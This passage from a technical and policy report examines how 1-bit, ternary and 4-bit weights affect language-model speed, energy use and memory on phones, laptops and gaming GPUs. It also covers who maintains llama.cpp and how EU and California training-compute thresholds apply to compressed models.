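The ceiling assumes that arithmetic takes no time. Maskey and colleagues use a simple model that includes it. Suppose that a processor multiplies an h × h weight matrix by the activations of m users at once. This number m is the batch size. With P bits per weight:

transfer time = P·h² ÷ (8 × memory bandwidth)

arithmetic time = 2·m·h² ÷ arithmetic speed

The processor can read the next weights while it computes with the last ones, so the total time is the larger of the two.

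The test card, an Nvidia L40S, can read 864 GB per second from memory and perform up to 362 trillion operations per second. For one user and a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, the arithmetic takes 0.4 microseconds. Reading the matrix takes 155 microseconds at 16 bits per weight and 12 microseconds at 1.25 bits, so in theory the low-bit version is 16 ÷ 1.25 = 12.8 times as fast.

Each additional user adds arithmetic but no extra reading of the weights. At 1.25 bits, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at about 32 users, and each user beyond that adds time. At 16 bits, this happens at about 418 users. Beyond that number, the same arithmetic limits the speed of both versions, so low-bit weights give no speed-up.

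| Users at once | 4.25-bit speed-up | 1.25-bit speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 128 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| more than 418 | 1 | 1 |

From about 111 users, one-bit weights are no faster than four-bit ones even in theory.

In tests with one user, the 4-bit matrix product ran 3.7 times as fast as the 16-bit one, almost as predicted. The 1-bit product ran 7.6 times as fast as the 16-bit one, slower than predicted, because each byte holds eight weights to unpack instead of two, and it used only about half of the card's memory bandwidth. The speed advantage shrank with larger batches and was gone by 256 users.

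The gap is wider for whole models. These are the three models that Maskey and colleagues built to take up the same memory:

| | 4B, 16-bit | 12B, 4-bit | 31B, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read per token | 7.0 GB | 6.6 GB | 6.1 GB |
| Ceiling | 124 tokens/s | 131 tokens/s | 141 tokens/s |
| Measured | 88.8 tokens/s | 79.3 tokens/s | 60.7 tokens/s |

The amounts read are below the 7.8 GB file size because the model needs only one row of its embedding table per token. The 31B model is the slowest of the three, although by the ceiling it should be the fastest. Besides the unpacking, it has more layers and longer activation vectors to process.

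At a fixed number of weights, fewer bits per weight make a model faster. The 12B model runs at 30 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, 79 with 4-bit and 120 with 1-bit. The gain from 16 bits to one is fourfold, well short of 12.8-fold, partly because the output layer stays at 16 bits.

### Kernels that unpack weights

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix product, on a particular type of chip. Ordinary kernels operate on 8- or 16-bit numbers. Expanding the whole model to that size in main memory would undo the compression, so a low-bit kernel reads the packed weights and expands them only after they reach the chip.

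Maskey and colleagues unpack the weights with a 256-entry table, which lists the eight 1-bit or two 4-bit weights that each possible byte value stands for. The kernel then applies the scale for each group of 64 weights.

Whether 1-bit weights make a model faster depends on the kernel. The team's own 1-bit kernel took 24 microseconds, compared with 182 for the ordinary 16-bit routine in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. When the team let PyTorch generate the 1-bit kernel automatically, it took 770 microseconds, which would have made the model about four times slower than with 16-bit weights.

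CPUs can unpack weights in a similar way. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, describes a program called Litespark-Inference that stores four ternary weights per byte. It combines them with 8-bit activations, using instructions that multiply and add several pairs of small integers at once. Arm reports roughly ten times the speed of PyTorch, but PyTorch is an easy baseline because it is not built mainly for this job.

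### Lookup tables that replace the arithmetic

A second kind of kernel avoids unpacking. It relies on the fact that a short group of low-bit weights can combine with the same activations in only a few ways. Two ternary weights have 3 × 3 = 9 possible combinations. For two activations stored as the integers 32 and −111, the nine possible sums are:

| | Second weight −1 | Second weight 0 | Second weight +1 |
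|---|---|---|---|
| First weight −1 | 79 | −32 | −143 |
| First weight 0 | 111 | 0 | −111 |
| First weight +1 | 143 | 32 | −79 |

The kernel computes these nine sums once and reuses them for every row of the matrix, so a matrix with 18,944 rows needs 18,944 lookups for this pair of activations. The packed weights serve as the address in the table, so the processor never multiplies or unpacks anything. It builds new tables for each token, but that takes little time compared with the lookups.

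T-MAC, a 2024 project from Microsoft researchers and others, introduced this method for running low-bit language models on CPUs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *1-bit AI Infra*, adapted it to ternary models in Microsoft's program bitnet.cpp, which has three kernels:

- I2_S stores each weight in two bits and unpacks it.
- TL1 gives each pair of weights a 4-bit code and looks up the sum.
- TL2 does the same for groups of three weights, using five bits per group.

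Three ternary weights have 27 combinations, too many for a 4-bit code. But every combination except all zeros has an opposite whose sum differs only in sign, so TL2 needs only 14 table entries and one extra bit for the sign. It uses 1.67 bits per weight, a sixth less than TL1. Wang and colleagues recommend TL2 when memory or bandwidth is limited, and I2_S when the processor can run many threads at once.

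### What bitnet.cpp gains

Wang and colleagues tested bitnet.cpp on two machines: a Mac with the M2 Ultra, a powerful desktop chip of the ARM type, and a laptop with an Intel processor of the x86 type. They compared it with llama.cpp running models of the same size at 16 bits. The speeds are in tokens per second:

| Weights | M2 Ultra, 16-bit | M2 Ultra, bitnet.cpp | Intel laptop, 16-bit | Intel laptop, bitnet.cpp |
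|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 114 | 194 | 31 | 119 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 52.4 | 3.3 | 18.8 |
| 13 billion | 8.8 | 33.8 | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| 70 billion | 1.7 | 8.7 | did not fit | 2.4 |
| 100 billion | did not fit | 6.6 | did not fit | 1.7 |

Across all model sizes, bitnet.cpp was 1.37 to 5.07 times as fast on the M2 Ultra and 2.37 to 6.17 times as fast on the Intel laptop. Larger models mostly gained more. The 5.07 figure comes from the 70-billion-weight model, whose 16-bit version takes 140 GB. The paper lists the Mac's memory as 64 GB, so either that result or the memory size must be wrong.

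The 16-bit baseline makes the gains look larger than they would be for most users. Someone running a model on a laptop would normally choose a 4-bit build, and compared with that, a ternary model stored in two-bit slots cuts the data read from memory by only about half.

The paper calls bitnet.cpp lossless, meaning it adds no errors beyond those already in the ternary model. On 1,000 prompts, it produced the same text as a 32-bit calculation every time, whereas llama.cpp's two ternary formats matched on only 1.4% of prompts. But even one different token in a hundred counts as a mismatch, so the match rate is a weak measure of the quality of llama.cpp's text.

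Microsoft updated the program in January 2026. *BitNet CPU Inference Optimization* describes adjustable block sizes, compressed embeddings, and kernels that process weights and activations in parallel. According to Microsoft's *bitnet.cpp* page, these changes make the program 1.15 to 2.1 times as fast as before, depending on the machine and the task.

### The 100-billion-weight model that nobody trained

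Microsoft also advertises that bitnet.cpp can run a 100-billion-weight ternary model on a single CPU at human reading speed, 5 to 7 tokens per second. Articles and posts about 1-bit models often repeat this claim. It refers to the 6.6 tokens per second in the table above, which was measured without a trained model. An appendix to the paper describes the tested models as "dummy setups", and Microsoft provides a script that creates such placeholders for sizes with no public model. The largest real model it lists as supported has 10 billion weights.

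The timing is probably sound, since these kernels do the same work whatever the weights are. If someone trained a ternary model of that size, it should run at about this speed on an M2 Ultra. But that is an expensive desktop chip, and the Intel laptop generated only 1.7 tokens per second. The test doesn't show whether such a model would write anything useful.

### Long prompts and long texts

Low-bit weights hardly speed up prefill, the processing of the prompt, because arithmetic limits its speed. PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit* reports that on a laptop with Apple's M4 Pro, the binary 8B model generates 131 tokens per second, against 16 for the 16-bit version, but processes a prompt at 472 tokens per second, against 434. On an iPhone, going from 4 bits to 1 makes generation 3.1 times as fast and prompt processing only 8% faster.

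Prefill speed therefore depends more on the chip than on the compression. thoddnn's *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit*, a copy of PrismML's page for the binary 27B model, lists prompt-processing speeds of 133 tokens per second on the M4 Pro and 421 on the newer M5 Pro, which has added units for AI arithmetic. Generation speed rose much less, from 26 to 44 tokens per second. At 111 tokens per second, an iPhone would take a minute and a half to read a 10,000-token document before it began to answer.

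Generation also slows as the text gets longer, because the processor must read the KV cache as well as the weights for each new token. In Bonsai 27B, only a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the text, but at 100,000 tokens the cache still takes about 6.5 GB at 16 bits, more than the 3.8 GB of binary weights. Reading it cuts the maximum generation speed by more than 60%. It also shrinks the advantage over a 17.6 GB "4-bit" build, which requires 4.6 times as much data per token when the cache is empty but only 2.3 times as much at this length. Storing the cache at 4 bits recovers most of these losses.

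### Why one user gains more than a data centre

When a provider decodes for hundreds of users at once, each read of the weights serves all of them. One-bit weights therefore add little or no speed, and unpacking them can slow decoding down.

The provider can still use the memory that compression frees. On an 80 GB GPU, a 27-billion-weight model leaves 26 GB for users' KV caches at 16 bits, 62 GB in the "4-bit" build and 76 GB in the binary version. Most of this gain comes from the step to four bits, which loses far less accuracy than the further step to one bit.

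A person running a model alone gets the full speed-up from low-bit weights but still leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle most of the time. In the L40S model, a single user keeps them busy about 3% of the time with 1.25-bit weights, compared with 0.24% at 16 bits. A provider with a large enough batch can keep them busy nearly all the time, so a data centre still gets far more text out of each chip.

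Speculative decoding gives a single user some of the benefit of batching. A small model, the drafter, guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. The drafter does not change the probabilities of the final text. On an H100, PrismML's drafter raised the binary model's speed from 105 to 144 tokens per second, a gain of 37%. Each check yielded about 3.6 tokens on average, but the speedup was smaller because drafting and checking also take time. On Apple's chips, checking several tokens at once does not yet make generation faster.

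### Energy, battery and heat

Reading fewer bytes saves energy, and so does finishing each token sooner. These are the measurements for one user, in joules per token (a 10-watt lamp uses ten joules per second):

| Model and device | 16-bit | Low-bit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B ternary, M2 Ultra | 3.0 | 1.1 | 65% |
| 7B ternary, Intel laptop | 11.3 | 2.0 | 82% |
| Bonsai 8B binary, M4 Pro | 1.7 | 0.33 | 81% |
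| Bonsai 8B binary, RTX 4090 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 76% |

The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues, who report that energy use fell by 55% to 70% on the M2 Ultra and by 72% to 82% on the Intel laptop across model sizes. The other rows are from PrismML, which estimates that one-bit weights use half as much energy per token as four-bit weights on an iPhone, where the 16-bit model does not fit.

On the page that thoddnn copied, the binary 27B model uses 0.275 milliwatt-hours per token on an M5 Pro laptop, against 0.63 to 1.32 for data-centre GPUs. That makes the laptop 2.3 to 4.8 times as efficient, which the page overstates as an order of magnitude. The GPUs also seem to have been serving one user each. If the highest figure is for the H100, the card was drawing about 500 watts for a single conversation at 105 tokens per second. A provider would share that power among many users and could well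 use less energy per token than the laptop.

Battery and heat limit inference on a phone. An iPhone 17 Pro Max generated 672 tokens per 1% of charge, or about 67,000 on a full battery. That is enough for 13 maths problems of 5,200 tokens each, or about 1 hour 40 minutes of continuous output at the phone's sustained speed of 10.8 tokens per second. The Decoder reports that the chip slowed slightly after a little over five minutes.

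In a hobbyist's tests on vipul.xyz, the MacBook's GPU reached 97 °C with llama.cpp and 91 °C with MLX. After using the model on a flight, the hobbyist concluded that the constant heat made it impractical to run for long. The rented T4 and L4 GPUs stayed at about 42 °C and 52 °C in their data centre.

### Chips that compute in four bits, but not in one

Recent GPUs can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers. In *RTX 5090*, a presentation for Nvidia, Blackstein (2025) shows how the lowest precision of the company's gaming chips fell from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. In his example, an image generator runs almost three times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Image generation, like prefill, is mostly limited by arithmetic, so 4-bit weights and activations can also speed up a language model's prefill.

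Such support also makes cheap hardware more useful for serving groups of users. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested models with 8 to 27 billion weights on three Blackwell gaming cards, partly in the new 4-bit formats. For applications with many simultaneous requests, the budget cards delivered the most work per dollar, with delays under a second.

One-bit and ternary weights have no comparable hardware support. PrismML writes that "No native 1-bit hardware exists yet" and that all its gains come from software on general-purpose chips. Some older Nvidia GPUs could multiply one-bit numbers directly, but only if both the weights and the activations were binary, and language models do not work well with binary activations.

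For a single user, dedicated circuits would mainly save the time spent unpacking. On the L40S, where the 1-bit kernel reached half of the available bandwidth, that could at most double the speed of a matrix product. Reading the prompt (prefill) would get faster only if the circuits also sped up the arithmetic. Until chip makers build such circuits, four bits will remain the lowest precision at which ordinary hardware can speed up both reading a prompt and writing the answer.

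## Which models now run on which devices

By late 2026, a high-end phone can run a compressed model with 27 billion weights, and a gaming PC can run one with more than 100 billion. The table gives a strong open-weight model for each kind of device. A dash marks a missing figure, and the laptop speed is an estimate.

| Device | Model | Format | Tokens per second | Hardware price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
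| Phone with 12 GB | Bonsai 27B | binary | 11 | – |
| Laptop with 16 GB | Bonsai 2.5 27B | ternary | about 13 | – |
| PC with a 12 GB gaming GPU and 32 GB of ordinary memory | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125B | several | 50–90 | – |
| RTX 5090 gaming GPU with 32 GB | Qwen3.8 27B | 4-bit | 20–60 | under $2,500 in August 2025 |
| High-memory personal computer | Edge0-145B | – | over 80 | – |
| PC with two RTX 5090s | Qwen3.8 27B, with long texts | 4-bit | 100–110 | over $13,000 |
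| Home server | GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 | – | – | £30,000–40,000 |

### Why a 12 GB phone has 6 GB for a model

The operating system, the display and background apps share the phone's memory with the model. iOS also limits how much memory a single app may use, and closes an app that exceeds the limit. PrismML reports that this leaves about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone. If the KV cache and activations need 2 GB of that, a conventional "4-bit" build at five bits per weight can have only about 6 billion weights. Binary weights raise the limit to about 28 billion, but the model loses accuracy.

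Edge0 (2026), a company that develops models for personal devices, reports that its 35-billion-weight model generates more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, using about 2.5 GB of memory. Even at one bit each, 35 billion weights would take 4.4 GB, so much of the model must stay in the phone's storage. This is practical only if generating each token uses a small part of the model.

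### How mixture-of-experts models trade memory for speed

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights for each token. It takes up 14 GB but generates 205 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, according to Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* The drawback is that memory must also hold experts that are idle most of the time. According to the research group Epoch AI, such a model performs better than an ordinary "dense" model with as many weights as it has active, but worse than a dense model with as many weights as it has in total.

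Idle experts can be stored outside the GPU's memory. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a program that runs the 125-billion-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a gaming PC. The model has 24,576 small experts and uses ten per token. Strata keeps the most frequently used experts on the GPU and the full set in the computer's ordinary memory. A lookup table of about 29 GB stays on the solid-state drive. Strata's developer reports 50 to 90 tokens per second on an RTX 5070 with 12 GB of memory, the amount that about a fifth of Steam users have on their GPUs. The computer also needs at least 32 GB of ordinary memory and about 80 GB of storage.

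When Hackaday tried it, the model confused facts about the site's founder and writers, but it did better at finding faulty code.

Edge0-145B similarly uses about 10 billion of its 145 billion weights at each step. Each group of 64 experts also shares two large matrices, so each expert stores only the few weights that make it different. Edge0 reports more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop, with peak memory use of 29 GB. But the company also says that a 40 GB library of experts sits in system memory, so the 29 GB figure probably leaves something out, and the model may not fit on a 32 GB laptop.

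### What an ordinary laptop can do

Engadget advises owners of 16 GB PCs to choose models with 7 or 8 billion weights, compressed to about four bits per weight. Apple's basic M4 chip generates about 24 tokens per second with a model of that size. The ternary Bonsai model has a file nearly twice as large, so it should run at a little over half that speed. It fits in 16 GB of memory if the user has few other programs open.

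Small models are already good at routine work. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports a developer's test of three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and recommends the smallest, E4B, for a Mac with 16 GB of memory. With thinking switched off, E4B passed 80 of the 87 checks that all three models took, and the largest, with 26 billion weights, passed 84. Nearly all versions could call tools, extract data from sentences and adapt a piece of code. E4B was much weaker at precise work, getting at most three of six text-search patterns right.

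The small gap between the models probably means most of the checks were easy. Thinking had mixed effects. It raised E4B's score on database queries from five out of eight to eight out of eight, but it reduced the number of working functions the largest model wrote from ten out of ten to five, and increased the time taken from 51 seconds to 14 minutes.

### Gaming GPUs and long texts

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B takes about 17 GB at four bits, so it fits on a gaming GPU with 24 or 32 GB. The KV cache has to fit in the remaining memory. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that an RTX 3090 or 4090, with 24 GB, could hold about 112,000 tokens in an 8-bit cache. That left no memory for the computer's display, so the testers recommend a second graphics card to drive it.

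Software mattered as much as the card. On one RTX 5090, the program vLLM generated 20 tokens per second and SGLang almost three times as many, but both limited the text to fewer than 38,000 tokens. Llama.cpp accepted the model's full 262,000 tokens, but took about half an hour to begin answering at long lengths. The older RTX 3090 did not have this delay, so Tom's Hardware suspects a bug. Two RTX 5090s handled the full length at 100 to 110 tokens per second.

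Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, costs about $5,000 and has 128 GB of memory, but the memory is slow. Engadget cites 38 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B and only 4.4 for the dense 70-billion-weight version. Such machines therefore work best with large mixture-of-experts models, and the 125-billion-weight Qwen model should fit at four bits.

### How far behind the frontier home hardware is

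In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming GPU could run models as good as the best models available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. It first worked out the largest model that would fit at four bits per weight. For a 27-billion-weight model on the 24 GB RTX 4090:

14.6 GB of weights + 7.1 GB of KV cache + 2.1 GB of overhead = 23.8 GB

The limit for the RTX 5090 was about 40 billion weights. Epoch AI collected test scores for the best open models below these limits, fitted one trend line to those scores and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between the two lines. The smaller open models lagged by 6.3 months on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and by just over 7 months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, they lagged by 12.4 months.

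The method leaves out models that run partly from ordinary memory, such as those run with Strata, and models compressed to fewer than four bits. Including them would probably shorten the lag a little. On the other hand, the method allows for only 8,000 tokens of text. Under the same assumptions, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens would need about 16 GB for its cache, which would reduce the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion weights.

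Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Later evidence on open models in general supports this. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

No newer study of the same kind seems to exist for home hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which lists the group's findings up to October 2026, has none. But Engadget gives scores from April 2026 that allow a rough check. Qwen3.5 27B, which needs 17 to 20 GB, scored 42 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting, which had come out eight months earlier. GPT-5 did better at its higher settings, so the true lag was probably somewhat longer, but still close to the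 2025 estimate. The best hosted models scored 57 by then.

Newer estimates cover open-weight models of any size, most of which need a data centre. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they lagged closed models by four months on average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Neither model runs at a useful speed on a gaming GPU, so these figures don't apply to home computers, although they are sometimes quoted as if they did.

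### Separating the causes

Better compression, training and hardware have all brought stronger models to home devices, but some of these improvements are more likely than others to keep doing so.

Cutting weights from 16 bits to one can shrink a model by at most 16 times. Most people who run models at home already use about four bits per weight. Going from there to binary weights reduces a 27-billion-weight model from about 18 GB to 3.9 GB, or 4.6 times, but loses much more accuracy than going from 16 bits to four. To shrink a model further, below one bit per weight, a developer has to remove weights or share them, as Edge0 does with its experts.

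Better training has improved models without making them larger. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in September 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a model of the same size from LG, scored 74% in July 2025. Neither fewer bits nor a better GPU can account for that gain. Part of it, however, comes from reasoning at length before answering, which takes more time and cache memory.

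Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured the trend for RAND, a policy research organisation. He used results for more than 5,000 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Each model's score was its average on six tests. For a given score and date, Puri took the models that had scored higher and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year. The calculation uses each model's size at 16 bits, so it doesn't include the further reduction from quantization. At that rate, 14 months of better training would reduce size as much as going from 16 bits to 1 bit.

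There are reasons not to project that rate forward. Epoch AI reports that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so Puri's "past year" is probably mostly 2024. The leaderboard also contained many variants that hobbyists had made from the same few models. Adding many small variants would lower the size at the 25% mark even if nobody had found a way to make the smallest good model smaller. Puri also warns that developers may have fitted models to the tests. The direction of the trend is well supported, but the factor of ten is much less certain.

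One reason for the improvement is that developers train small models on far more text than before. Epoch AI found that training data per active weight in open models grew 3.1-fold per year after 2022, to about 20 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. The extra training costs the developer more but does not increase the memory a user needs.

Device memory has grown more slowly. Nvidia's top gaming GPU had 24 GB of memory in 2020 and 2022, and 32 GB in 2025. Apple's iPhone 17 Pro and 18 Pro both have 12 GB.

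Some hardware is also getting more expensive. The DGX Spark cost $3,999 when Nvidia began selling it in 2025, and its price had risen by about a quarter by September 2026. According to a study of llama.cpp discussed below, prices for a GPU powerful enough to run Meta's first Llama model started at $1,599 in 2023 and had reached about $3,399 by 2026. The shortage of memory chips is probably part of the reason. Higher prices make models that need less memory more valuable, but they also mean fewer people can afford hardware with more memory.

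### What remains out of reach

The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3 takes about 1.56 TB in its original 4-bit format, and the developers of vLLM recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre GPUs for it, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Even Inkling-Small, a smaller model from the American company Thinking Machines, needs at least 180 GB.

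Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on Artificial Analysis's index in September, the best open model that fitted on one server was 10 points behind the top model, and the best that fitted on a single GPU was 23 points behind. The single GPU may be a data-centre card, so the gap for a gaming GPU could be wider. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

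*Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) describes the experience of an academic who spent £1,500 on two used RTX 3090s in 2024. The cards run Qwen3.8 27B at more than 50 tokens per second. He considers the model better than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and thinks it could do about 70% of the tasks he gives to AI agents. But he can't tell in advance which ones it will fail, so he hardly uses it for anything important.

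Hegghammer estimates that a home server for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would cost £30,000 to £40,000. That looks too low for Kimi K3 unless the owner compresses the model further or keeps most of it in ordinary memory, which would make it slow. He instead rents access to large open-weight models from a European company that promises not to store his data. The model he uses most costs $0.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Anthropic's Claude Fable. At such prices, saving money is a weak reason to buy a powerful GPU, but people who need to work offline or don't want any company to handle their text still have a good reason.

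Long agent tasks are also slow. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each. A gaming GPU generating 60 tokens per second would need almost an hour to write them. An iPhone generating 11 tokens per second would need five hours and about three full battery charges. Reading files and tool results would take additional time.

### Who keeps local inference working

Downloaded weights are useless without a program that can run them on the user's device. One such program is llama.cpp, which popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied who develops it by classifying 7,681 code changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026.

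Companies that publish models do little of the work of supporting them in llama.cpp. Among 69 model families with at least five changes each, the model's owner contributed a median of zero changes. Llama.cpp's core team made 34% of the changes, and people with no known affiliation made 30%. If these contributors do not add support for a new model design, most people at home cannot use the model, even though its weights are public.

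Hardware makers are much more active because they want their chips to run models well. In 2026, Nvidia's engineers made about half of the changes to llama.cpp's support for Vulkan, a graphics standard meant to work on every brand of GPU. At least one of their additions works only on Nvidia hardware. The code specifically for Nvidia's GPUs is the most developed, although people outside Nvidia maintain most of it.

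Hugging Face has become the most important organisation. It hosts the models, and its staff contributed the tool that converts them to llama.cpp's format and the feature that downloads them from its site. In February 2026 it hired Gerganov and the rest of the core team. Individual contributors made about 65% of the accepted changes in llama.cpp's early days and now make about 30%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that local inference moves control to these organisations instead of removing it. Their evidence supports this for new models and devices, where a few people decide what becomes easy to run and how soon, but much less for models people already have. Llama.cpp's licence lets anyone copy and modify the code, and a saved copy of the program and the weights will keep working whatever Hugging Face or Nvidia does.

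## Training-compute thresholds and chip controls

The inputs to AI are data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but they cannot copy a chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the rest:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.
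- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip.
- It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply is concentrated, because a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips.

These reasons apply to data centres. A laptop running a compressed model draws about as much power as one running a video game, and millions of people already own suitable hardware. Governments use compute to regulate AI in several ways, though, and compression affects some much more than others.

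### Thresholds as a first filter

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it as an easy-to-apply first filter. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to decide which models regulators should know about and developers should test. The test results would then determine the safety measures.

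Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) is presumed to pose "systemic risk". One Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, would take about 1,000 years at full speed to perform that many operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights. A lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps to identify "general-purpose" models, whose developers have lighter duties such as documentation.

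California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold.

### Compression neither removes duties nor creates them

Rounding a model's weights does not change how much compute went into training it. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases only a 1-bit version has the same EU duties as if it had released the original. Low-bit training takes as many operations as ordinary training, so it does not avoid these duties either. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that anything the original developer does to a model later, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model.

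Other people who compress the model almost never acquire duties of their own. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, if they cannot estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

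An A100 running at full speed would take about 30,000 hours to reach even the smaller of those limits. Rounding a finished model usually takes a few hours, and even OneBit's binary training took only about 1,340 GPU-hours. The Commission set the limit high so that people could adapt models without taking on a developer's paperwork. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

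California's law probably also doesn't cover someone who only compresses a downloaded model, since it defines developers by the compute they used. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, dealt with modified copies more directly. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, a copy fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new model, and one fine-tuned with less as a "derivative" of the original.

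Nobody has a clear duty to test a compressed copy of a model unless the developer releases that copy. A compressed copy can behave differently from the model the developer evaluated. For example, Gemma 4 31B called tools it did not have about twice as often at 4 bits as at 16. The lack of testing matters more for reliability than for dangerous abilities, because compression usually weakens a model's abilities.

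### Most home models were below the threshold already

At six operations per weight per token, a model with 27 billion weights would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. Training a 27-billion-weight model on that many takes 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold and 3% of California's. Reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data add to the total, and developers seldom publish how much compute they use for these. Still, most models that fit on a phone or gaming PC after compression were probably below both thresholds in their original 16-bit form.

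The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Epoch AI found that models people run at home trail the best models by 6 to 12 months, so this power will rarely apply to them. A model that was among the best a year ago is as capable as it was then, but it no longer matches today's best, so it would have to qualify through its impact.

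Better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, by one estimate by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, what took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take about 10²⁴ in 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes a 2024 critique by the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and considers the link between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing.

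Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold can be an imperfect filter if closer examination follows, and that regulators can adjust it because efficiency improves gradually. This is a good defence of thresholds as a way to find the most capable new models, but it doesn't address models that stay below the threshold and are still capable enough to do harm.

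It is also unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Lowering it would keep pace with efficiency gains, but it would also cover more small developers and models that have turned out to be harmless. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Thresholds have another weakness, unrelated to compression. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. These models are among the most capable in the world, and California's threshold would miss most of them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still catch many.

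Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for an industry-wide limit based on pre-training loss. This is the model's error at predicting text after the first and usually largest stage of training. Kaplan compared that loss with a general capability score for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
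| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 much more capable. A limit on pre-training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. Pre-training compute has become a poor guide to capability for the same reason. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, although continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP.

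Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later stages usually took about 1% as much. That advice now looks outdated. The EU and California count later training too, but the Claude figures suggest that even a complete count can miss very capable models.

### Operations per second times bits

Chip controls restrict who can buy hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China. The 2023 version of the rules rates each chip by its total processing performance:

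total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

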